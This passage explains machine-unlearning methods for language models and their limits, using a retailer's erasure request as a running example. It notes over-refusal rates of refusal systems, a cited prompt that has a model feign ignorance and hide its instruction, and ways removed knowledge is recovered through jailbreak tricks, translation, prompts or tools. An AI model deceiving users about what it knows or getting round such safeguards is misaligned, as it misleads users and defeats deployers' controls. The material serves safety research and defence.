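Complaint: Your adviser hung up when I mentioned my hearing aid.
Category: Service

Complaint: My doorbell is broken.
Category:
```

The four correct examples limit the effect of the wrong one. Without them, the model could become less confident about Mrs Okafor's complaint than a model that had never seen it, and could start to misclassify other people's complaints. The firm has to add this text to every query, or at least to every query that resembles her complaint.

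### Testing whether the record still shows

The method succeeds if the model's confidence on the removed record looks like that of a model that never trained on it. Because training is partly random, a fair test has to compare two groups of models. Pawelczyk and colleagues call theirs LiRA-Forget:

1. Fine-tune ten models on random portions of the data, so that five have trained on the forget set and five haven't.
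2. Give the first five the unlearning prompt, and measure their loss on the records in the forget set. The loss is low when a model is confident of the true label.
3. Measure the loss of the other five on the same records, without the unlearning prompt.
4. Fit a bell curve to each group.

An observer who sees one model's losses then computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = ∏ p(loss on the record | trained on it, then unlearned) / p(loss on the record | never trained on it)

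where ∏ means that the observer multiplies together the ratios for all the records in the forget set. If each of two records has a loss that is three times as probable under the first curve as under the second, Λ is 9, and the observer has good reason to think that somebody unlearned them. If the two curves coincide, Λ is always 1 and the observer can only guess.

The researchers fixed the false positive rate at 1%, so perfect unlearning would also reduce the detection rate for unlearned models to 1%.

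Five models per curve is very few, and a crude detector makes unlearning look more effective than it is. The test is also excessive for a firm like the retailer, which would have to order ten fine-tuned models to check the prompt. Training a single new model without the complaint would make the prompt unnecessary.

### Results

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 25,000 records at a time, mostly film reviews, product reviews and news articles sorted into two to four classes. They then removed 1, 5, 10 or 20 records. In 14 of 16 comparisons on Bloom 1.1B, which has 1.1 billion weights, their prompt made the removed records harder to detect than gradient ascent on the weights did.

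Gradient ascent was a weak baseline. With 5 or 10 removals, it left the records easier to detect than if nobody had tried to remove them. With few removals, it kept the model more accurate than the unlearning prompt did, but at 20 removals the model's accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy with the prompt stayed about level. On the product reviews, the prompt lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

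The prompt worked better on larger models. With ten film reviews removed, the improvement over doing nothing rose from 42% for a Bloom model with 560 million weights to 54% for one with 7.1 billion. The method also worked on Llama 2 7B.

It cost much more on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, where the researchers replaced the removed answers with answers to other questions:

| | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Accuracy |
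| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 records, no unlearning | 2.41% | 72.0% |
| 5 records, unlearning prompt | 1.83% | 68.7% |
| 10 records, no unlearning | 2.47% | 72.2% |
| 10 records, unlearning prompt | 1.40% | 60.3% |

The prompt removed about three-quarters of the detection above 1%, the best possible score, for ten records and two-fifths for five. But even with no unlearning, the observer caught fewer than 3 models in 100. The firm would give up 12 points of accuracy for the observer to catch one fewer in 100.

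Two control experiments show that the prompt needs both the removed record and a wrong label on it. When the removed record kept its correct label, the prompt failed to bring detection close to guessing. When a random training record was given the wrong label instead, the prompt was considerably less effective than the full method at preventing detection at false positive rates of 1% and below.

Unlearning worked best with four or six correct examples. With only two, the observer could rank an unlearned model above an untouched one 67% of the time, compared with 58% when nobody had unlearned anything. The wrong label had lowered the model's confidence so far that the observer could detect the removal.

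### Limits of the method

The models were small by current standards, and nearly all the answers were a word or a short phrase. Pawelczyk and colleagues say it is unclear how to use or test the method when a model writes at length. *In-Context Unlearning for Text Summarization using Large Language Models* (Gallipoli and Cagliero, 2025) has since applied the idea to summaries, but a lyric or news article in a model's pre-training data has no label to flip.

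Every removal makes the prompt longer. On Llama 2 7B, a query took 0.42 seconds with one removed record in the prompt and 1.64 seconds with 20. The largest number tested was 20, which a retailer with one removal request a week would reach in under five months.

The test also covers only the removed records. If the fine-tuned model learned from Mrs Okafor's complaint how to sort complaints about dead relatives' accounts, it can still do so, and LiRA-Forget would not detect this. The prompt roughly cancels one visible effect of the training. Anyone who queries the fine-tuned model without the prompt gets the original behaviour.

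### Could this satisfy an erasure request?

Adding Mrs Okafor's complaint to the prompt with a false category would almost certainly not satisfy her erasure request, because the prompt would contain the data she wants erased. The retailer couldn't delete the complaint from its own systems while the fine-tuned model was in use. The complaint was one row among 10,000 before her request, but now the retailer would send a copy to the developer with every query. If it sorts 1,000 complaints a day, it would send hers 1,000 times a day, with her name and the false category attached.

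The prompt might leak as well. Outsiders can sometimes infer which records a prompt holds, and Pawelczyk and colleagues leave open whether somebody could steal the text of an unlearning prompt. A firm could try disguising the complaint by leaving out the name and any mention of the husband, but the control with a random record suggests that the text has to be close to the original to work. The researchers did not test a reworded copy.

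### Refusal rules for a stream of requests

A firm can avoid keeping each record in the prompt if it keeps a description of what to refuse. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, built a system that writes such descriptions automatically. For each removal request it works through these steps:

1. Group the texts in the forget set into clusters by meaning.
2. Show a language model some examples from each cluster, and have it write one rule in plain English describing the kind of request to refuse.
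3. Store the rule with the centre of its cluster, and delete the texts.

The system first measures how far a user's question is from the nearest cluster centre. If it is far away, the model answers normally. If it is close, a language model checks whether the question matches any of the three nearest rules, and the system refuses to answer if it does.

Pan and Wang tested this on WMDP, the questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. For comparison they used a simpler filter that puts two questions to a language model: does this concern a subject such as biology or computer science, and would it be suitable for a college exam? It refuses if the answers are yes and then no. With Qwen3-14B, the results were:

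| | Biology refused | Computer security refused | Chemistry refused | General questions wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-question filter | 47.0% | 59.6% | 75.7% | 28.4% |
| Refusal rules | 96.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 3.3% |

The refusal rates are high partly because the system derived its rules from the same questions that the test then used, and set its distance threshold so that at least 95% of each request's questions would count as close. The results are therefore little evidence of how it would handle a new question on a dangerous subject, which is what matters to a government that wants a capability blocked.

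Reworded and translated questions are a better test. Pan and Wang tried these on 20 of the invented authors in TOFU, and compared their rules with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise questions from the forget set:

| Questions about the removed authors | Refused by the rules | Refused by the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original English | 92.5% | 100% |
| Reworded English | 94.0% | 92.0% |
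| French | 93.8% | 49.2% |
| Portuguese | 92.5% | 11.5% |
| Russian | 94.5% | 11.3% |

The classifier performs better on the original wording, so a firm that tested only that wording would choose it. The rules still work when the text is translated because the program that measures distance was trained on many languages. They also worked against two standard tricks, in which the user asks the model to play a character without restrictions or orders it to ignore its instructions. Both attacks were fixed in advance, and a persistent user could probably improve on them.

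Adding requests did little harm, unlike repeated gradient ascent. Pan and Wang submitted 20 requests in sequence, each covering five authors, until the system held 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by at most about two percentage points, and the system wrongly refused 2% to 5% of the questions about other authors. Staff can also withdraw a rule just by deleting it.

Both checks are needed. With Llama 3 8B, the distance check alone wrongly refused 5.0% of general questions and the rules alone refused 27.4%, but together they refused 3.1%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 customer questions a day would still wrongly refuse about 30 of them, although questions about kettles are probably easier to distinguish from hazardous biology than some general exam questions are.

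The system can also give its verdict and write an answer in one call to the model, after which a program replaces the answer with a refusal if the verdict is yes. This halves the number of calls, but refusals on the biology questions fell to 91.1%. The model also writes the forbidden answer before the program replaces it, so a carelessly configured log could keep it.

### Who the rules would affect

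Pan and Wang call their system privacy-friendly because it deletes the forget set and, they say, nobody can recover the texts from the rules and cluster centres. This claim is more plausible for a large forget set than for one person's request. In the 20-request test there was roughly one rule for every five questions. If Mrs Okafor's complaint were the only text in a request, the firm would still be keeping her data in a new form, because the cluster centre would be the numerical version of her complaint and a rule precise enough to match it would have to mention a widow and her late husband's account.

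A vaguer rule blocks legitimate requests. If the assistant refuses to discuss dead customers' accounts, it won't help other widows close them, though a model that had never seen Mrs Okafor's complaint would.

Refusals can also expose the people they are meant to protect. Somebody could ask the assistant about many names and note which ones it refuses to discuss. One refusal might be a mistake, but repeated refusals to differently worded questions about the same person would suggest that the person had asked the firm to remove something. A retailer can avoid this by having the assistant refuse to discuss any private individual except the logged-in customer. The retailer then needs no list of blocked names, and the rule also covers people who never made a request.

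### Filters on the output

The simplest output filter compares the model's reply with the protected text before anybody sees the reply. To block a song's lyrics, the retailer could cut them into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, turn each run into a one-way code and discard any reply that contains a matching run. The filter then needs no readable copy of the song. It will miss translations, deliberate misspellings and paraphrases, so the retailer should test it on those. For addresses, a general check is better than a list. The software can remove any street address that doesn't appear in the logged-in customer's own order.

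A subtler kind of filter adjusts the model's token probabilities while it writes. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, do this with two smaller models. They fine-tune one on the forget set and the other on the retain set, and then change the main model's probability for each possible next token:

log P_new = log P_main − α × (log P_forget − log P_retain)

Suppose the main model gives "husband's" a probability of 0.6 after "my late". The small model trained on the forget set gives it 0.5, and the other small model gives it 0.05. With α set to 1, the formula multiplies 0.6 by 0.05/0.5 to get 0.06. If both small models give a word the same probability, the formula leaves the main model's probability for that word unchanged. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

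The method assumes that the forget set changes a small model in much the same way as a large one. If the gap between the small models is always m times the gap between the main model and a retrained one, then setting α to 1/m gives exactly the retrained model's probabilities. Real models won't satisfy this exactly, but the results on the news articles in MUSE came close. The main model was Llama 2 13B and the small ones were versions of Llama 2 7B:

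| | Word-for-word recall of removed articles | Knowledge of removed articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Two-model filter | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model scores 21.0 for recall without having read the removed articles, so the other two methods overshoot. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues chose α by trying four values and reporting the best, which would be harder for a firm without a retrained model for comparison.

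They also ran the filter on Llama 2 70B, a model too large for their hardware to run the methods that change weights. However, the filter requires three models to process every token, and all three must divide text into tokens in the same way. The operator also needs the main model's token probabilities, so the filter suits a developer or a firm that hosts an open model, but the retailer can't use it.

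The filter is a poor answer to an erasure request for another reason. One of its small models was trained specifically on the data in question, so it may well have memorised that data more strongly than the main model did. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves warn against presenting the filter as permanent deletion.

### Telling a model to forget

A much easier method would be to instruct the model in its prompt to withhold the content. For a comparison, *Cortex* (2026), a work on moving information from the context into the weights, used a prompt telling a small Qwen model that it had no knowledge of ten people, including Stephen King and Confucius. The prompt also told the model to pretend not to know them if a user asked, and never to reveal that it had been told to do so.

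An instruction like this lists the names it is meant to protect, and it also makes the model give false answers. If Mrs Okafor asks the assistant whether the retailer still has her complaint, "I don't have any information on that person" could be false, and she may be asking because she wants to check. "I can't discuss that" is truthful, but it reveals that there may be something to discuss.

Small, older models were bad at following such instructions selectively. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, named a piece of knowledge in the prompt and wanted the model to reply "forgot" to questions about it while answering other questions as usual. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on questions about real authors:

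| Method | Replied "forgot" when it should | Answered other questions correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction with five examples | 90% | 25% |
| In-context unlearning | 0% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning to obey a "forget this" marker | 85% | 80% |

With five examples, the model mostly learned to say "forgot" to everything. In-context unlearning scored zero because the scoring counts "forgot" responses, and that method supplies wrong answers instead of teaching the model to say "forgot". Takashiro and colleagues object to supplying wrong answers because a model that gives one hasn't forgotten the right answer, and the user may believe the wrong one.

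Their own method, fine-tuning, worked best on this test. But when they looked inside the fine-tuned models, they found that the right answer still formed in the middle layers and remained until near the end. Only the last layer switched to "forgot", so the fine-tuning had taught the models to withhold the answer.

### Forgetting something said earlier in the conversation

Users also ask assistants to forget things they have just said. If the message is still in the context, the model has to ignore text that it can read. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICLR) tested this with ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 conversations. Models did well when there was nothing to forget, but struggled to ignore some of the earlier information while keeping the rest. A better memory for the conversation didn't make a model better at this kind of forgetting.

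*Unable to Forget* (2025) also reports that the model found the right item less often as the number of similar items before it grew. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of earlier items doubled, and instructions to ignore those items helped only a little.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. They wrote 50 long conversations between invented users and an assistant, with 135 requests to forget something. Some requests covered a single fact, and others a whole subject, a period of time or a conclusion that the assistant could draw from other facts. Each conversation had a second version in which small talk replaced the requests. A model generally got credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the second version, so it couldn't score well just by having a bad memory.

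In one set-up the model simply had the whole conversation in its context, including the request to forget. In others, a separate memory program stored facts from the conversation and looked them up later. Some of the results were:

| Model and set-up | Forgot on request | Resisted attempts to extract the fact | Still recalled other facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole conversation | 26.8% | 27.6% | 73.3% |
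| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whole conversation | 53.6% | 32.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 memory program | 8.5% | 4.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem memory program | 37.9% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LangMem memory program | 40.6% | 35.7% | 74.0% |

With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek forgot twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, but this was partly because it refused too often. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to recall a fact it hadn't been asked to forget, it said it didn't have the information. The extraction attempts were fairly simple: indirect questions, role play, yes-or-no guesses, multi-step questions, and prefixes known to weaken refusals.

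No set-up fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard was severe, because one wrong answer about a request, or about the other facts in that conversation, counted as failure. But the separate scores were also poor. When a user replaced an old fact with a new one, the stronger models usually gave the new one, but often revealed the old one when questioned.

The memory programs failed mostly because several had no way to delete anything, so they stored the request to forget alongside the fact. LangMem could delete, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also removed facts that the user wanted to keep, such as a street address.

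The retailer's own software assembles the context, so when a customer says "forget my address", the software can delete the message containing the address, and the replies that drew on it, before the next query. This is a better solution than an instruction to the model. A model could help find those replies, but a person or a fixed rule should confirm the list. The assistant shouldn't tell the customer that the address is gone until the software has deleted it.

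### Matching the method to the purpose

In-context unlearning has some merit as a stopgap, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using it to patch a model until the next version is ready. But the retailer has a simpler option. On the day Mrs Okafor's request arrives, it can switch off the fine-tuned model, go back to the developer's original model with eight invented complaints in the prompt, and order a new fine-tuning run without her complaint. Staff can then delete her text immediately. The sorter may be less accurate for a few days, but in-context unlearning also reduces accuracy. In-context unlearning is worth considering only if the original model performs so badly that customers would suffer, and only with a fixed date for removing the prompt.

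Rules and filters are a reasonable way to control output, and often the only way for a firm that rents its model. They work best in combination, but the same request can get past both. A user who asks for the lyrics in Portuguese, for example, may get past an English rule and receive a Portuguese reply that the text filter doesn't recognise. If a rule on questions misses 5% of attempts and a filter on replies misses 10%, the two together will therefore probably miss more than the 0.5% expected if their misses were independent. Staff should test the whole chain with the same translated and reworded requests, and count how many ordinary customers the chain blocks.

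None of these methods deletes anything from the weights, and Pan and Wang say this of their own system. The block exists only in the retailer's software, so other firms that rent the same model can still get the lyrics from it, as can anyone at the retailer who connects directly to the developer's service. A publisher that wants the lyrics removed from the model has to ask the developer.

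## When removed knowledge is supplied again in the prompt

Because of ununlearning, Shumailov and colleagues argue that removing knowledge from a model's weights can't block content by itself, however well the removal works.

### The argument step by step

In their tiger example, a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build from the axioms. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The argument then runs:

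1. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly, so the model is just like one that never read about tigers.
2. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for permitted subjects. Without "striped", for example, its answers about zebras would get worse.
3. A model that can learn in context can take up a new concept from a description.
4. A user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat.
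5. The model can now answer questions about tigers roughly as it did before the removal.

If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question about tigers, the claim is that

M(x) ≈ M′(description + x)

The argument first assumes the best possible unlearning, which leaves a model equivalent to one never trained on tigers. That model can still learn about tigers from the prompt, so a better unlearning algorithm wouldn't help. Exact unlearning only removes what the model learned about tigers in training, but the developer wants a model that can't reason about them at all.

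Shumailov and colleagues apply this idea only to developers who want to block content, and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. If the retailer erases Mrs Okafor's complaint and somebody later pastes a copy into the assistant, the model is reading the copy, so the erasure hasn't failed. Bogen and colleagues extend the idea to privacy, but they are concerned with what a model can infer about a person from supplied details.

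The last step of the argument is the weakest. From the description "a big striped cat", a model can learn what a tiger looks like and guess some of the rest from other cats, but it can't work out which countries tigers live in. How close M′ gets to M depends on the subject, and Shumailov and colleagues did not measure this experimentally.

A developer could also challenge the second step by removing some of the supporting knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that maps the facts a model can use to derive the unwanted one, then looks for a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route to that fact. The method produced much deeper forgetting than removing the fact alone. It should help against a user who only asks clever questions, but a user who knows one of the missing links can supply it in the prompt.

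Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers as long as a model is in use, although they expect filters to be imperfect too. They also consider teaching the model that certain subjects are off limits, but the developer would have to foresee every harmful use, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which questions are worth pursuing.

### A model that never learned the subject

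O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the ideal case in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. A program flagged every document containing at least two keywords from a list. The stricter version of the filter dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. The milder version also dropped all flagged documents in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

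The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. On the removed subject, they scored near chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The models answered them once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the subject.

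This confirms only the easier half of the ununlearning argument. The models had to find an answer that was already in the abstract, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract. In the tiger example, a model has to build the answer from parts. The test doesn't show whether a one-line definition would have been enough.

### Better filtering

Filtering before training has improved since then. One problem was that filters discarded a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

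Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

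Rathi and Radford found that filtering can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the removed subject, despite the worry that a model may need to know a subject to recognise such questions. After the same refusal training, a model that had seen a blank marker in place of each medical token refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. They think the model simply learns to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

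Shilov and colleagues instead train on everything, but let text labelled as biology change only a small set of neurons and attention heads, which they set to zero at the end. This handles mislabelled documents better, because what the model learns from unlabelled biology tends to end up in the same neurons and heads. In a model of 254 million weights, restoring the lost ability took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million tokens after the strictest filter they tried. Their method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

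In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi interleaved ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent to suppress the unwanted subject, again medicine. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These figures describe how much training it takes to bring knowledge back, but a passage in the prompt needs no training. Heavy filtering might still make a supplied passage less useful, because filtering can also remove some of the axioms. Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A user would have to explain much more to such a model. But these were small models, and the filtering also made them slightly worse at biology, a subject the researchers wanted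 to keep.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that being rude requires no precise knowledge, while a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a developer can find.

### Circuit breaking

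To block the use of a supplied passage, a developer has to change how the model reads. Circuit breaking does this by adding small trainable sets of weights, called adapters, to several layers of a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues put them at six layers. Training has two aims. When the model reads harmless text, its activations should stay as they were. When it reads text on the forbidden subject, the new activations h should be at right angles to the original ones h₀:

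(h · h₀) / (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖) = 0

This quantity is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction. When it is 0, the new activations have no component in the old direction, so the later layers lose the signal they used. RMU has a similar effect.

The scrambling happens while the model processes its input, so it affects a passage in the prompt as well as knowledge in the weights. On the 1,000 questions, filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answers even when the prompt included the abstract.

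Circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Using both methods gave the best overall protection, though no defence withstood a combined attack.

### When the model fetches the passage itself

A user may not need to supply anything if the model can search for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, used NPO to remove knowledge of the *Harry Potter* books and of real public figures from a Qwen model of 4 billion weights. They then gave the model tools such as web search and document retrieval. A higher score in this table means that more of the unwanted knowledge came out:

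| Model | *Harry Potter* | Public figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| Unlearned, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| Unlearned and trained not to look, with tools | 15.8 | 47.5 |

Tools help any model answer questions, so part of the rise is unrelated to unlearning. But they raised the unlearned model's score on the books by 20 points and the original model's by only 5. Unlearned models also generally used their tools more often when a question involved the removed subject.

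For the last row, the researchers trained the model in a simulated environment while a second model graded each whole attempt. A refusal or an uninformative reply earned 1 point, searching for the forbidden answer lost half a point, and revealing it lost 2 points. Separate rewards for helpful answers on other subjects kept the model from refusing everything. The training removed much of the recovery but not all, and Chen and colleagues warn that the learned behaviour may not carry over to tools unlike the simulated ones.

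Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, say an agent (a model that can act through tools) has forgotten a fact only if nobody can recover it through the weights, the stored memory or the permitted tools. The agent's overall score is its worst score across these three routes. This is mostly good news for a firm like the retailer, which controls the memory and the tools.

### Does the person already have the knowledge?

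An obvious reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that whoever can supply the passage may already have the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which a person could use without the model. The relevant quantity is

uplift = what a person can do with the passage and the model − what the person can do with the passage alone

The open-book test looks much less alarming by this measure. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the uplift would be close to zero even if the model answered all 1,000 correctly.

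The reply is much weaker when a short hint lets the user draw on far more knowledge than the hint contains. For example, five words about a big striped cat give the user access to everything the model knows about cats. Bogen and colleagues describe two such cases. In one, the user already has dangerous instructions but can't follow them, and the model explains the difficult parts. In the other, the user knows nearly everything, and the model supplies one missing piece that looks harmless. They don't try to settle whether a search engine would have helped as much, which probably varies by case.

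An evaluator can measure how large a hint a model needs by asking it the same questions with no help, with a one-line definition, with a partial explanation and with a full passage. The evaluator can then compare the model's scores with those of people who have the same material but no model. If the model's score jumps after one line, the removal has achieved little, but if the model needs the full passage, the user at least has to find that passage first. Bogen and colleagues point out that safety tests of unlearning, including the many that rely on WMDP, often don't test the model with supplied information.

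### Supplying knowledge only to trusted users

A model's ability to use knowledge supplied in its prompt can also help a developer that controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use material out of the weights and in a separate database, which the model may read only when serving a trusted user. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get full answers about this material, while other users would get very little of it.

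A service that limits knowledge to trusted users needs a way to decide whom to trust. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that experts sort sensitive content into categories by risk. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, the middle category would require proof of identity, and the highest would require a professional certificate, such as one in biosafety. A program would classify each answer while the model was writing it. If the user lacked the right credential, the service would refuse and tell them which check was missing. In doubtful cases it might answer but log the exchange more closely.

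Wybitul argues that the burden would be modest. An identity check costs under $2 per user, and even a crude system that required one for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries. But the proposal is untested. It would link people's names to sensitive questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

Wybitul's check applies to what the model writes, and the database restriction applies to what it can read from the database. Someone can bypass the restriction by pasting in a passage of their own, so a service would need to check the answers as well. Neither control helps once a developer has published the weights, since anyone who runs a copy can leave the checks out. Developers could also confine a subject to certain weights. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein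 Language Models* (2026), this can produce two models from one training run, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without.

### The opposite complaint

Many deployers want a model to use knowledge supplied in the prompt, although the discussion so far has treated this as a problem. For example, a customer who types her address into a retailer's assistant expects it to arrange a delivery, even if the developer once removed that address from the model's weights.

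In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (ICML 2026), Peng, Afshar and colleagues tested whether unlearned models can still use removed knowledge when the prompt supplies it. They were concerned with what they call benign but protected content, such as book chapters and a user's own records. They applied six unlearning methods to two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, to remove 5% of the facts about invented authors in TOFU. They then asked about the removed facts twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the answer included.

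When the prompt supplied the removed fact, the six methods cut the quality of Gemma's answers by between 15.5% and 100%. In one case, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, but the model unlearned with NPO replied that she grew up in Tokyo. The model unlearned with RMU produced meaningless syllables. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones. It reduced answer quality the least on both models, but it also left more of the removed knowledge in place.

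Peng and colleagues trace the damage to the forget loss. It pushes down the words and activations connected with a fact, and nothing in the objective tells the model to behave differently when those words appear in the prompt. Their remedy adds a third part:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss + γ × context loss

The context loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Both receive the question q with the supplied fact c, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next token:

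context loss = Σ p_new(token | q, c) × log( p_new(token | q, c) / p_original(token | q, c) )

Suppose there are only two possible answers. With the fact in the prompt, the original model gives Karachi a probability of 0.9 and Tokyo 0.1. If unlearning has reversed these probabilities, the context loss is 1.76 (using natural logarithms). It falls to zero when the new model's probabilities match the original's. The forget loss still applies when the prompt omits the fact, so the model learns to use the fact only when the prompt includes it.

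These are the results for three of the methods, as graded by another model on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | Fact not supplied, standard | Fact not supplied, with context loss | Fact supplied, standard | Fact supplied, with context loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
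| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU gives the best result. With supplied facts it goes from useless to nearly perfect, and it still recalls almost nothing without them. NPO's forgetting weakens, as its scores without the fact rise. The rise is only 0.06, but that is a relative increase of about a third on Gemma and over 40% on Qwen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising supplied facts more heavily can weaken forgetting slightly.

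The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works, because training and testing used the same forgotten facts with the same kind of supplied answer. In one example, the improved RMU model also handled a paraphrase and a passage that required simple reasoning. Performance fell when the researchers placed the fact in a longer text or mixed it with contradictory statements, but it stayed well above the standard methods. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights.

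Unlearning can also damage a model's responses to prompts that aren't about the removed fact. *RA²* (2026) describes unlearned models that do well on general tests but fail at harmless reasoning when a prompt merely mentions something close to the removed subject, such as a related name or citation.

### Why a deployer has to choose

O'Brien and colleagues count it as a success when circuit breaking stops a model from using a supplied passage, while Peng and colleagues count the same behaviour as damage. Both judgements are reasonable because the two groups have different content in mind. But for any one question and passage, the probability of a correct answer can't be both high and low. If a student and a would-be poisoner send identical text, a model that receives only the text must treat them alike. Adding "I am a doctor" to the prompt doesn't help, since anyone can type it. A deployer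 therefore has to decide whether the model should use supplied passages for each kind of content, or rely on information from outside the prompt, such as a verified login.

Exact unlearning supports Peng and colleagues' position. A model retrained without a fact can normally understand that fact in a prompt as well as it understands any other. By this strict definition, a model that can't use the fact when someone supplies it has lost too much. Preventing a model from using supplied facts is suppression, which a deployer should want only when the content is dangerous regardless of who supplies it.

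| Content | Nobody supplies it | Somebody supplies it | What the deployer has to control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A private address | The model doesn't give it | The model uses it for the person it belongs to | Whose records enter the prompt |
| A novel | The model doesn't recite it | The model discusses, explains or summarises it | Where the text comes from, and how much the model copies out |
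| A hazardous method | The model can't provide it | The model doesn't help, except for verified users | The subject itself, in both prompts and answers |

If Mrs Okafor asks the retailer to forget her address, then orders a lamp and the assistant garbles the address she types in, the removal has hurt the person who asked for it. Redoing the fine-tuning without her record avoids this, and a developer that can't afford to retrain could add a context loss to its unlearning method. The greater risk is that the software puts her record into someone else's conversation. The retailer should therefore limit both lookups and answers to the logged-in customer's data, and let the model use what it receives.

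Suppose the removed text is a novel. A reader who pastes in a page and asks what a word means should get an answer. The case is different when a reader asks for the third chapter and the assistant supplies it from an unlicensed copy online. Chen and colleagues give almost this example, and they don't treat all retrieval with a credited source as a failure. It is a failure when the rights holder is entitled to have the text withheld, because the reader still gets the text even if the source is named. Making the model unable to read the novel would block the second request, but it would also block the first. It is better to restrict retrieval to licensed sources and filter long copied passages from the output. The filter can ignore text that the user pasted in, so that someone can still have a page of their own manuscript corrected.

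When the removed knowledge is a hazardous method, the deployer should accept a somewhat less useful model, because giving a student a wrong answer does far less harm than giving an attacker a right one. A developer that publishes its weights has to build the protection into the model, by filtering the data before training and by circuit breaking, and should assume that a determined user may get past both. A developer that keeps its weights private can also filter prompts and answers, and give verified professionals a way past those filters.

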